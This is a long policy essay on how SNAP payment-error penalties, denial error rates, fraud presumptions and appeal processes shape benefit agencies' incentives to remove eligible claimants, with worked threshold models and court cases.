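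The people who write the rules may know little about how others apply them. GAO's *Combating Fraud*, a July 2026 review of federal programmes that states run, describes how federal agencies and states can see less of what happens to funds as they pass to contractors and subcontractors. A similar chain separates Congress from the caseworker who closes a family's food-stamp case, so Congress influences that caseworker mostly through the errors it measures and penalises.

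### What the payment error rate counts

In SNAP, the federal food-stamp programme, states decide who qualifies and how much each household gets. Until now the federal government has paid the full cost of the benefits. This has given states limited financial reason to prevent overpayments, so the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) measures each state's accuracy.

Every month, a state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and work out the correct payment. According to APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026), a guide from the association of state human-services agencies, the correct payment depends on the household's circumstances in that month. The payment error rate is overpayments plus underpayments, divided by the benefits the state issued.

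Overpayments and underpayments are added together and do not cancel out. If a state pays one household $100 too much and another $100 too little, it has made $200 of errors. A payment to an ineligible household counts in full. Small errors do not count, and the cut-off in the 2024 fiscal year was $56 a month.

USDA (2026) announced a national rate of 10.62% for fiscal 2025, slightly below the 10.93% that USDA (2025) reported for the year before. Neither figure measures fraud, because an official's typing error counts the same as a claimant's lie.

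The 2025 budget law made this rate far more important. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026) explains what states will have to pay from October 2027.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs | Bill for a state that issues $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | $50 million |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | $100 million |
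| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

For the first year, each state can use the lower of its 2025 and 2026 rates. After that, its bill will depend on its rate from three years earlier. Based on the 2025 rates, Brookings counts nine states that would owe nothing because their rates are below 6%, and 35 that would owe between 5% and 15%.

The law gives the other six states and the District of Columbia more time because their error rates are so high. A state with a rate of 13.33% or above in 2025 does not start paying until October 2028 at the earliest, so a state at 13.2% would have been better off for a while with a slightly higher rate. In October 2026, a Senate bill to delay the charges by a year for everyone was still pending.

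The sharp steps also make very small differences expensive. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Reports Low SNAP Payment Error Rate for 2025* gives the state's rate as 5.9%, and one-tenth of a percentage point more would have put it in the 5% band. Because the rate comes from a sample, a state this close to the line could cross it by chance, even if its work got no worse.

### How cutting off eligible households can lower the rate

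A sample of households that receive payments excludes those the state has wrongly cut off. The state can therefore lower its measured error rate by dropping the kinds of cases in which errors are common, even if the households are eligible.

A hypothetical state pays 100,000 households $300 a month each, with a payment error rate of 8%. In 10,000 of them, people work irregular hours or several jobs. Each household in this group is eligible for about $300, but the state gets its payment wrong by an average of $90, too high half the time and too low the other half. The table compares two ways to bring the state's error rate below 6%.

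| | Now | Cut off all 10,000 | Correct 70% of their errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits per month | $30 million | $27 million | $30 million |
| Payment errors per month | $2.4 million | $1.5 million | $1.77 million |
| Payment error rate | 8.0% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| State's bill per year | $36 million | $0 | $0 |
| Benefits eligible households lose per year | $0 | $36 million | $0 |

Cutting off the 10,000 households saves the state $36 million a year, exactly what the households lose. Federal spending is $324 million either way. Correcting the errors saves the state just as much and leaves the households with their food money, but the state has to pay people to do it. The budget law also cut the federal contribution to states' administrative costs from about half to a quarter in October 2026, which made correcting errors less attractive.

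The payment error rate also implies a removal threshold. Dropping a household lowers the rate whenever the expected share of its payment that is in error exceeds the state's current rate. If a household is entitled to either its whole payment or nothing, that share is the probability that it is ineligible. A state with an 8% rate can therefore lower it by dropping any such household that is more than 8% likely to be ineligible. This corresponds to a cost ratio of 0.087, lower than even the average of 0.19 from the American survey on access and fraud.

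A state can do this without a deliberate plan. If it asks for more payslips, shortens deadlines and requires people to reapply more often, the households with the most complicated lives will drop out at the highest rate.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that opposes the cost-sharing rule, already sees signs of this. Its *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* reports that some states have added significant paperwork to reduce errors. In Arizona, the number of people on SNAP fell by 25% between July and November 2025. It fell slightly faster among children than adults, which suggests that the law's tougher work rules for adults were not the main cause.

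CBPP's *As Millions Lose SNAP, Senate Farm Bill Proposal Ignores Urgent Need* reports that more than 4 million people nationally had lost SNAP by March 2026. Many of them no longer qualified because the same law narrowed eligibility, so not all of these losses were false removals. Neither the Arizona figures nor the national ones show how many people were still eligible.

### The measure of wrongful denials

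USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* describes a separate measure, the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), for cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended benefits. A case counts as an error if the decision was wrong or the state followed the wrong procedure.

The latest national figure, from USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), is 43.81% for fiscal 2024, down from 44.52% the year before. States with accurate payments do not necessarily do well on this measure. The table combines USDA's figures with the payment error rates that CBPP lists for the same year, and shows what each state would owe at its payment error rate.

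| State | Payment error rate, 2024 | CAPER, 2024 | Share of benefits owed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 3.28% | 7.07% | 0% |
| Utah | 5.74% | 67.15% | 0% |
| Iowa | 6.14% | 45.70% | 5% |
| Texas | 8.32% | 66.47% | 10% |
| Massachusetts | 14.10% | 21.08% | 15%, after a delay |
| Georgia | 15.65% | 82.30% | 15%, after a delay |

Utah would pay nothing and Massachusetts would eventually pay the maximum, although Utah's error rate for denials and terminations was more than three times as high. Iowa has since reduced its payment error rate below 6%, and Iowa HHS (2026) announced that the state would therefore owe no federal penalties in 2028. The number of eligible Iowans the state turned away does not affect whether it owes a penalty.

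CAPER has counted late decisions and faulty notices as errors since fiscal 2012, as USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024) explains. A correct rejection therefore counts as an error if the state's letter is unclear, so these figures do not mean that two-thirds of the people Utah turned away were eligible. CLASP (2023), an anti-poverty organisation, criticises USDA for combining procedural errors with wrongful rejections and points out that USDA does not calculate how much money wrongly rejected households should have received.

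CAPER can also miss people who lose benefits they qualify for. FRAC (2026), which campaigns against hunger, gives the example of an applicant who cannot reach a caseworker for the required interview. The state records a failure to complete the interview, and CAPER counts the denial as correct.

A high CAPER adds nothing to a state's bill under the new cost-sharing rules, which base charges only on the payment error rate. The older federal penalties, which remain in force, also use the payment error rate. A state with a high CAPER may have to write a corrective action plan. Congress used to fund bonuses for states that did well on CAPER, but the 2018 farm bill abolished them. A state can therefore save tens or hundreds of millions of dollars by reducing payment errors, but has no comparable reason to reduce wrongful denials.

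States' goals can look more balanced than their incentives. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* sets goals of 6% for payment errors and 1% for errors in denials and terminations. The state's case and procedural error rate (CAPER), which measures the second kind of error, was 53.56% in 2024.

### Using AI to get below 6%

States would have less reason to cut people off if they could correct payments cheaply. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates one way to do this, in which an experienced caseworker checks a case after a colleague works out the household's benefit and before the state pays. There isn't time to check every case, so the simulation compares three ways to choose which ones to check.

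The first approach uses a risk model, trained on audited cases from fiscal 2022 and 2023, to rank households by how likely their payment is to be wrong. Staff work down the list and check certain parts of each file, such as earnings or rent. The second uses a language model to read every file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that does not match the income a caseworker entered. The third combines the two. Staff check the flagged discrepancies first, starting with the riskiest households, and then search the riskiest files that have no flags.

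Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had recorded in 2024 and, without having a language model read any files, assumed that AI would flag 80% of those visible in the paperwork and that 80% of its flags would be right. Chohlas-Wood also assumed that checking a flag would take five minutes and correct a real error 80% of the time. Without a flag, checking one part of a file would take ten minutes and have a 50% chance of correcting any errors there.

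In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above 6%.

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Risk model alone | 25 |
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Both together | 26 |

The risk model typically cost about seven times as much as the combination where both reached the target. AI flags worked very well in California, but in Massachusetts the errors they could find were too few to bring the state below 6%. A language model cannot flag income from a job that the household never mentioned.

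The cost advantage largely follows from the assumptions. If labour costs the state $30 an hour, a five-minute check costs $2.50. Since 64% of these checks would correct an error, each correction costs about $3.90. A ten-minute search costs $5, and if one in five of the places searched contains an error, each correction costs $50. The combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions, but these tests cannot replace a trial on real files. AI alone could bring 14 to 27 jurisdictions below 6%, depending on which errors it could detect.

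The objective was to get below 6% while spending the least on reviews, so wrongful denials do not count. The data could not have included wrongful denials anyway, because they cover only households that received benefits. The public files also leave out households that auditors found ineligible. The simulation therefore contains no false removals or false retentions, only eligible households that received the wrong amount.

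Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that the results do not show whether these tools would reduce wrongful denials, and warns that extra checks could slow approvals or lead to burdensome requests for documents. Still, the results weaken the financial case for cutting people off. In most states the reviews would cost far less than even the lowest penalty, and they would correct underpayments as well as overpayments. A state could also run the same system on the files of people it is about to reject. This would catch some of the same typing errors, but fixing them would not reduce the state's bill.

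### Medicaid and British fraud savings

The headline measure for Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, also concerns payments. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, puts improper payments at about $31 billion a year, or 5.1% of Medicaid spending. Almost 80% of them result from insufficient documentation, so improper payments with other causes make up about 1% of spending.

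A payment without the right documents may still have gone towards an eligible patient's care. If the missing document concerns the patient's eligibility, a state can avoid an improper payment by finding the document or by ending the patient's cover, and both have the same effect on the headline rate. States must review a sample of Medicaid denials and terminations, but the results are not part of the 5.1%.

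British agencies' savings estimates have a similar gap. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) reports that the Government Digital Service believes better use of data could save up to £6 billion a year. The service took the savings from one example at the Department for Work and Pensions and applied them to the estimated fraud and error across government. The estimate leaves out the cost of achieving the savings.

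Savings from fraud checks are hard to measure even afterwards, because nobody can observe a fraud that a check prevented. An agency might instead count the payments it expects to avoid each time it ends a claim, but this would count false removals as savings. Suppose it ends 1,000 claims worth £1,000 a year each, and 200 of the claimants were eligible but missed a letter. It would report savings of £1 million a year, including £200,000 it owed to eligible people.

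In its own advice on risk scores, the audit office treats a wrong flag mainly as wasted staff time. It recommends adjusting the software and the number of investigators to get the greatest return after staff costs. If an inquiry costs £50 and finding an ineligible claimant saves £1,000, an agency that follows this advice should investigate anyone who is more than 5% likely to be ineligible. Suppose the inquiry also costs an eligible claimant £200 in lost wages and worry. That cost is as real as the investigator's time, although it does not appear in the agency's accounts, and counting it raises the threshold to about 21%.

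### When a lopsided error pattern calls for an explanation

Economists call it a "principal-agent problem" when one party acts for another but has its own interests and knows things the other does not. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) applies the idea to automated decisions, treating the public as the principal and the agency or company that runs the system as its agent.

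Officials have a reason to prevent the errors they will be blamed for and to neglect the rest. Automation leaves that incentive in place but moves the choice of which errors to prevent from the official who handles each case to the people who design or buy the system, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. These people can also keep the details secret by arguing that disclosure would help cheats or reveal a company's trade secrets.

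Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with the pattern of errors, which an agency can publish without telling anyone how to cheat. A system that rarely makes either error gives little cause for suspicion. If a moderately accurate system makes far more of one error than the other, the agency should have to justify the difference. If it can't, it should have to disclose more about the system's design, perhaps in stages and perhaps only to an oversight body.

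In their food stamps example, they consider it almost certainly worse to deny help to a family that needs it than to give help to a family that does not, so a system that cannot avoid both errors should make more false retentions than false removals. They call a wrongful denial a "false negative" because they define a positive decision as one that benefits the person. An agency that makes more false removals may have a good reason, but it may also have found that overpayments get it into trouble with its overseers and wrongful denials do not.

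The test can point in opposite directions depending on whether errors are counted by number or by rate. The screen in the earlier example wrongly flagged 1,980 eligible people and missed 100 ineligible ones, so it made almost 20 times as many errors against eligible people. By rate, it looks lenient, because it wrongly flagged 2% of the eligible and missed 10% of the ineligible. Cofone and Strandburg mostly use rates, so an agency could pass their test even if 69% of its flags were wrong. The agency should therefore also publish the odds that someone at its threshold is ineligible.

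SNAP is a harder case for the argument because Congress created the lopsided incentive. A state that neglects wrongful denials can reply that it is responding to penalties set by elected representatives. This explains the state's conduct, but it does not show that the public wants eligible families to lose food assistance, and the state still has a duty to pay those who qualify. Disclosure would still be useful because Congress could see what its penalties encourage.

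### Gilman's case against presuming fraud

Gilman thinks the bias goes deeper than the choice of error measure. Gilman argues that US welfare agencies start from a "fraud-first presumption" that claimants are cheating, and that software then applies this suspicion to far more people.

Gilman quotes a former caseworker who said that staff could lose their jobs for accidentally approving too much, but faced no repercussions for denying benefits to eligible people. A caseworker in that position who is unsure about a file has good reason to reject it. The penalties on states encourage denials too, although one caseworker's account can't show how common such pressure on staff is.

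A Colorado study of food-stamp fraud hearings found that judges accepted weak evidence of intent as clear and convincing. In some cases, the claimant's signature on a complex 16-page application was enough. The effective threshold was therefore much lower than the legal standard suggests.

Gilman would replace the presumption with a "support-first" approach. Agencies would simplify their rules, test software before using it, and publish how many accusations it makes and how many are wrong. They would also avoid the word "fraud" until a person had found, on the balance of probabilities, that the claimant intended to deceive. This last step would improve on automatic accusations, but it implies a cost ratio of only 1. It would also be a weaker standard for punishing someone than the one the Colorado judges already had to apply.

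The proposal most relevant to error costs is to make vendors pay when accusations prove unfounded. A vendor that earns $100 for each overpayment it correctly flags and loses nothing for a wrong accusation will profit from flagging anyone who might owe money. If each wrong accusation costs it $500, it will flag only people who are more than 83% likely to owe, because 500/(100 + 500) is 0.83. The contract then sets the cost of a wrong accusation at five times the reward for a correct one, a ratio the public can read and argue about. The vendor would also have a reason to discourage appeals, so someone else would have to decide which accusations were wrong.

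Gilman argues that claimants rarely commit deliberate fraud. In SNAP, states attributed almost 60% of the money they overpaid to their own mistakes, according to 2018 congressional testimony that Gilman cites. A system that assumes the claimant is at fault would therefore be wrong about most of that money. But nobody knows the exact rate of fraud among claimants. The Congressional Research Service's *Errors and Fraud in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2018) found no overall rate for the program. Without one, it is hard to justify a presumption of widespread fraud, but also hard to prove that fraud is very rare.

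### Why agencies also have to answer for fraud

Agencies have good reason to worry about losing public money. GAO estimates that the federal government loses between $233 billion and $521 billion a year to fraud, based on data from 2018 to 2022. In Britain, the National Audit Office estimates that fraud and error together cost between £55 billion and £81 billion in 2023–24. Money that goes to criminals cannot help the people a programme exists to serve, and taxpayers may stop supporting an agency they think ignores theft.

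Gilman accepts that some of this fraud is real and large. During the pandemic, between 11% and 15% of US unemployment benefits went to fraudsters, many of them organised groups using stolen identities. GAO also describes thieves who steal from claimants by skimming money from their electronic benefit cards, which leaves an eligible family without food even though the agency paid the right amount.

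But these totals do not justify a low threshold for removing ordinary claimants. GAO's estimate covers the whole federal government, including false invoices from contractors and embezzlement by officials, neither of which would be prevented by scoring food-stamp households. Stopping a criminal group that files thousands of claims under stolen names requires good identity checks when people apply, which need not disturb those whose identity is already clear.

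GAO reviewed 20 of the largest federal programmes that states and other bodies administer, and found that only five had both identified their fraud risks and assessed how likely each one was. Another five provided no assessment, including SNAP, whose assessment USDA was revising. Without a complete assessment, an agency can't show that its checks target the costliest fraud, whatever weight it gives to wrongful removals.

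Agencies need to answer for both false removals and false retentions. If only false removals carried a penalty, agencies could avoid it by never removing anyone, just as they can now reduce payment errors by paying fewer people.

### What disclosure can do when nobody counts false removals

Cofone and Strandburg want agencies to publish error rates, as does Gilman. This works only if the agency finds out about its errors, but a person who has lost a benefit usually disappears from its records.

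Suppose an agency removes 1,000 people, of whom 300 are eligible. If 60 of them appeal and win, the agency may report an error rate of 6%, though the true rate is 30%. If it then makes appeals harder and only 30 people win, the reported rate falls to 3%. Requiring the agency to disclose this figure would reward it for making its mistakes harder to correct.

A better method is to draw a random sample of removals and have independent reviewers investigate each one, whether or not the person complained. If the true error rate were 30%, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within about 4.5 percentage points of it. Cofone and Strandburg also suggest intensive review of a set of cases as one way to estimate errors. The reviewers should contact the people concerned, because a file marked "failed to complete interview" does not show whether anyone answered the phone.

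USDA already samples denials and terminations for CAPER, so it could build on that work. It would need to separate wrong decisions from faulty letters and calculate the benefits eligible households lost. It could then count those benefits in the payment error rate. In the earlier example, the state that cut off 10,000 eligible households had $1.5 million of payment errors a month and withheld another $3 million. Together these are 15% of the $30 million it should have paid. Its error rate would rise from 8% to 15%, instead of falling to 5.6%, and it would owe the maximum share of benefit costs.

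This combined rate would still weigh a dollar wrongly withheld the same as a dollar wrongly paid. Congress could give the withheld dollar more weight, which would require it to choose a cost ratio in public. Publishing error rates alone is unlikely to have the same effect. USDA has published a national CAPER above 40% for two years running, and states are still penalized only for payment errors.

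## How the chance to contest a removal changes the threshold

The harm from a false removal depends on whether it is corrected and how soon. A claimant who gets a wrongly stopped payment back within a fortnight loses far less than one who never gets it back. *Contestability* is the extent to which a person can learn of a decision, challenge it and have it corrected in time. An agency whose decisions are easy to contest can justify removing people on somewhat weaker evidence, but only if the people it wrongly removes do contest and win.

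### What an appeal is worth in the threshold formula

A simple model with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Let L be the loss from a false removal that nobody ever corrects, and let D now stand for the smaller loss when the agency corrects it after a delay. Let a be the chance that a wrongly removed person contests the decision, and s the chance that the contest succeeds. The agency then corrects a false removal with probability a × s, so the expected cost of a false removal is

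R = (a × s)D + (1 − a × s)L.

The threshold is still R/(R + K), where K is the cost of a false retention. The table uses L = 100, D = 10 and K = 10.

| Wrongly removed people who contest | Contests that succeed | Expected cost of a false removal | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 80% | 92.8 | 9.3 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 90% | 27.1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| All | 100% | 10 | 1 | 0.50 |

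The chance to appeal hardly changes the right threshold if only one eligible person in ten uses it, even when hearing officers side with 80% of those who do. Making the hearings perfect would reduce the cost of a false removal only from 92.8 to 91. Persuading three in ten to appeal, with no change to the hearings, would reduce it to 78.4.

Appeals also lose their value when the correction comes too late. A traveller who gets off the No Fly List after a funeral has still missed it. A voter whom the county reinstates a week after an election has lost the same vote as one who never contested the removal. For that election D equals L, so a false removal costs 100 however many people contest, and the threshold returns to 0.91. The federal bar on mass removals in the last 90 days before an election fits this reasoning.

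The model leaves out the effort of contesting, the cost of hearings and the ineligible people who win, all of which raise the threshold. In the row where 90% contest and 90% of them succeed, if each contest costs the person 3 and the agency 2, the expected cost of a false removal rises by 4.5 to 31.6. If half of the ineligible people also contest and a fifth of those win, a correct removal prevents only 9 of the 10 units of harm and adds 1 unit of hearing costs, so it is worth 8. The threshold is then 31.6/(31.6 + 8), or 0.80 instead of 0.73.

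### Why the affected person should be able to start the review

Shavell's *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) explains why an agency may do better to spend money on appeals than on checking every case more carefully before it removes anyone. People who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong. A right of appeal uses that knowledge, and the higher tribunal hears only the cases that people bring. Anthony Nel knew he was a citizen as soon as he read the county's letter, whereas officials would have had to search for proof on each of the 2,724 people Texas flagged.

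An appeal process works best if only people with good cases appeal. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) states that, for this to happen, appealing must cost less than the expected gain for someone who suffered an error and more than the expected gain for someone who did not. Suppose a benefit is worth $2,000 to a claimant, and an eligible person has an 80% chance of winning an appeal while an ineligible person has a 10% chance. The expected gain is then $1,600 for the eligible person and $200 for the ineligible one. If an appeal costs $500 in time and documents, only the eligible person will appeal. If it costs $100, both will appeal, but adding a $300 fee would deter the ineligible person. If it costs $1,800, neither will appeal, but an $800 subsidy would lead only the eligible person to do so.

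The same fee or subsidy does not suit everyone, though. A salaried claimant may lose no pay by spending a day at a hearing, while an hourly worker may lose a shift's wages, so a fee that discourages a well-off ineligible person can also discourage a poor eligible one. Voting fits the condition particularly badly because one vote will almost never decide an election. Many citizens would not spend a day getting their registration back, even though the public has a strong interest in their being able to vote. For them, the process has to take almost no time or money.

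Courts can have the opposite problem of too many appeals. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, notes that people who appeal do not pay their opponents' costs or the court's, which encourages too many appeals, and that about three-quarters of US appeals fail. He proposes letting people choose a cheap preliminary review instead of a full appeal. In his example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The court learns from the review whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. On those figures, a case is worth a preliminary review if its initial chance of success is between about 23% and 69%, and should go straight to a full appeal if the chance is higher. A benefits agency could do something similar by having a second official check the file or telephone the claimant before anyone arranges a hearing.

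Appeals can also change how carefully officials make their initial decisions. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) argues that the threat of reversal leads decision-makers to decide better, and that this costs little if they decide well enough to avoid appeals. *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert, 2019) uses a formal model of trial judges to show that they may put less effort into getting cases right when the losing side can appeal. In the model, judges who strongly dislike being reversed also favour the side with more resources, even if they have no personal bias. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a caseworker who removes the claimants least likely to complain. If software makes the decision, the threat of reversal works only when whoever can change the match rule or the threshold, such as a vendor, learns of reversals.

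### How one stage should depend on the next

An appeal is a later stage in a process that begins when someone's record is flagged. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, studied legal proceedings in which a decision-maker at each stage can drop the case or spend money to learn more. If later stages impose liability too readily, earlier stages should generally let fewer cases through. A county that cancels the registration of anyone who ignores a letter should therefore use a strict match rule to decide who gets the letter. Florida instead used a loose match rule for its felon list.

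A very strict later stage does not by itself justify a loose first one, because the agency may spend a great deal on cases it later drops. Kaplow also counts the harm done when the prospect of proceedings discourages people from doing something harmless. An eligible family that stops claiming benefits because it dreads another demand for payslips loses about as much as one the agency cuts off, but it does not appear in the figures for removals or appeals.

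*Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2017) finds that the best rule for an early stage is different in kind from the best rule for the final one. The final decision can depend on how strong the evidence is, but the decision to investigate further also depends on what the investigation would cost and whether it could change the outcome. A 60% suspicion that a claimant is ineligible is worth pursuing if one phone call would settle the question, while an 80% suspicion that nobody can test may not be.

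### When the agency relies on appeals that do not work

An agency that expects appeals to fix its mistakes will lower its threshold and make more mistakes. The three score bands from the earlier example show what happens if appeals then fix fewer mistakes than expected. The high band contains 500 ineligible and 20 eligible people, and the middle band contains 300 ineligible and 160 eligible. An agency that assumes it will correct every false removal has a cost ratio of 1, so it removes both bands. The table gives the net benefit, with L, D and K defined as before.

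| What happens to eligible people | Remove the high band only | Remove the high and middle bands |
|---|---|---|
| All contest and win | 4,800 | 6,200 |
| 90% contest, and 90% of those win | 4,458 | 3,122 |
| 10% contest, and 80% of those win | 3,144 | −8,704 |

Adding the middle band is right only if appeals are almost perfect. If one eligible person in ten contests their removal, adding it makes a useful programme very harmful, because about 166 of the 180 eligible people the agency removes never get their place back.

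A lower threshold can also overload the appeals office. Suppose the office has time for 150 hearings, and 90% of eligible people and 20% of ineligible people ask for one. Removing only the high band produces 118 requests, which the office can handle. Removing both bands produces 322, so more than half of the people who appeal get no decision in time. If the office hears cases in random order and a late decision is worth nothing, the net benefit of removing both bands falls from 3,122 to about −3,900. The backlog harms everyone who appeals, including eligible people in the high band, whom the agency would have removed under either threshold but reinstated promptly under the higher one.

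An agency should therefore measure how often it corrects false removals before it lowers the threshold for removal on the grounds that people can appeal. Until it knows, it is safer to assume that nobody appeals.

### Who contests and who wins

To contest, a wrongly removed person has to receive the notice, open and understand it, and act before the deadline. If 80% of people receive the notice, 60% of those understand it in time and 40% of those contest, only about 19% contest overall. With MiDAS, the process could fail at the first step, since people might never see the online questionnaire.

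The Michigan review also showed that an absence of appeals is weak evidence that decisions were correct. The state reversed 85% of the fraud findings made by computer alone, although nobody had appealed against them. In Miami-Dade County, successful appeals accounted for only 40% of the known errors on the list of suspected felons. The real share was probably lower, since nobody found every error. If appeals corrected 40% of false removals, the cost of a false removal in the model would be 64 and the threshold would be 0.86.

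Fuller figures exist for disability benefits in the 1970s. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a ruling on how the government could end these benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court compared the reversal rates that the two sides put forward.

| What the rate measures | Reversal rate |
|---|---|
| Appeals by people who had already lost a first reconsideration | 58.6% |
| All denials, counting reversals at every stage | 12.2% |
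| All denials, leaving out reversals at the first reconsideration | 3.3% |

The rates differ mainly because each is a share of a different group of people. If the first and last describe the same cases, fewer than 6% of the people who were denied benefits took their case past reconsideration. The Court described 12.2% as the overall rate of error, but that figure counts every unappealed denial as correct, so the true rate could have been much higher.

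It could also have been lower, because a reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. People could submit new evidence at any point, and officials arranged fresh medical examinations in 30% to 40% of the appealed cases. Someone whose back got worse between the two examinations might win an appeal against a decision that was right when the agency made it.

### What health insurance shows about appeal rates

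More recent data come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare cover. These plans often require approval before treatment. A refusal differs from a removal because the patient stays insured and their doctor or hospital can appeal for them. Failed appeals also go automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen with removals at most agencies. The data are useful for understanding patterns in appeals, but the rates don't apply to voter rolls or benefits.

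*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Insurers therefore overturned about 9% of all refusals, at least in part.

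These figures leave the share of refusals that were wrong very uncertain, because nobody reviewed 88.5% of them. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unreviewed refusals were correct, to 98%, if all of them were wrong. It would be 81% if the unreviewed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, but people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true rate is probably lower.

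The success rate of appeals can even lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion. The government-run Medicare programme requires advance approval for a few services, and KFF reports the 2022 results for three groups of them.

| Service | Refusals that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance journeys | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain outpatient hospital services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
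| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Appeals about equipment succeeded most often, but so few people appealed that the programme overturned the smallest share of refusals. An agency could produce the same pattern by making appeals harder, since only people almost certain of winning would bother. Making appeals easier might lower the success rate while correcting many more mistakes.

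Differences between organisations are just as hard to interpret. Among large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, the success rate of appeals ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. A high rate may mean that an insurer refuses too much at first, that doctors leave documents out of their first request, or that the insurer willingly corrects its decisions. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports an average of 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025, against 47% for private plans in Medicaid and 43% for those in a federal insurance marketplace. One suggested reason is that Medicare Advantage insurers look harder at an appeal because they know an independent reviewer will see any refusal they uphold. The 67% covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it does not prove that the rate fell from 80.7%.

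Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so an insurer that reports a success rate of zero may have rejected a thousand appeals or received none.

### What a model learns from appeals

Developers may want to retrain a scoring model on successful appeals, since each one identifies a case that the system got wrong. But if they record people who did not appeal as ineligible, they train the model on the agency's uncorrected mistakes.

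Suppose an agency removes 500 people from each of two groups of claimants, and 150 of the 500 in each group are eligible. People in the first group have good access to advice, so 60% of those wrongly removed contest their removal, compared with 10% in the second group. In both groups, 80% of these contests succeed.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ineligible | 350 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
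| False removals corrected | 72 | 12 |
| Labelled ineligible afterwards | 428 (86%) | 488 (98%) |

A model retrained on these labels will rate the second group as riskier, although the two groups are identical. It will then flag more people in that group, and because they seldom appeal, the next set of labels will seem to confirm its ratings.

Appeals don't reveal false retentions, because people don't complain about receiving money they shouldn't have. If an agency learns only from successful appeals, it hears only about people it should have kept. It may raise the threshold after each appeal and never see how many ineligible people it now misses. Depending on how the developers use the data, the same appeals can make a system too harsh towards people who don't complain or too lenient overall. Treating uncontested removals as unknown avoids the excessive harshness. To avoid both problems,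 the agency also has to investigate random samples of the people it removed and the people it kept.

### A hearing before or after the removal

New York once stopped welfare payments before holding a full hearing. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits* (1969), a law-review article, describes a mother of four who lost her benefits after her landlady wrongly reported that her husband visited every night. She waited four months for a hearing. In that time the landlord evicted the family for unpaid rent, and the children lost weight and fell ill. The family moved in with the mother's sister, who had nine children and was also on welfare.

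She joined the lawsuit that became the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). By the time the Court heard the case, New York City gave people seven days' notice and let them send a written statement to a senior official, but they could not appear in person or question witnesses until after their payments stopped. The Court ruled that before stopping payments, the city had to hold a hearing in front of an impartial official, where people could speak for themselves and challenge the evidence.

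The Court's main reason was that a person on welfare may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that someone who must spend each day finding food is less able to pursue an appeal. In the model, stopping payment before the hearing raises D, the loss during the delay, and lowers a, the chance that the person contests at all. Both make a false removal more harmful, so an agency that pays nothing until the hearing needs a higher threshold than one that keeps paying.

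Six years later, in *Mathews*, the Court allowed the government to end disability benefits before a hearing. Officials had ended George Eldridge's benefits after reading his health questionnaire and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The Court said the procedure a person is owed depends on three things: how much the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. This resembles a cost-benefit test. If a hearing would prevent a wrongful removal in 5% of cases, and each wrongful removal does $10,000 of harm, a hearing is worth up to $500 per case.

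The majority thought disability benefits differed from welfare because they did not depend on financial need and the decisions rested mostly on medical reports, which doctors could explain in writing. Food stamps and other programmes might support a family while it waited for a hearing. The Court also worried about paying ineligible people until their hearings, and warned that the money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

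Some of the Court's own figures seem to weaken the case for the ruling. A final decision after a hearing took more than a year from the date payments stopped. In 1965, half of the families of disabled workers had less than $940 in savings and other liquid assets. Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the benefits ended, and that the parents and children had to sleep in one bed.

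### Who should receive payments during an appeal

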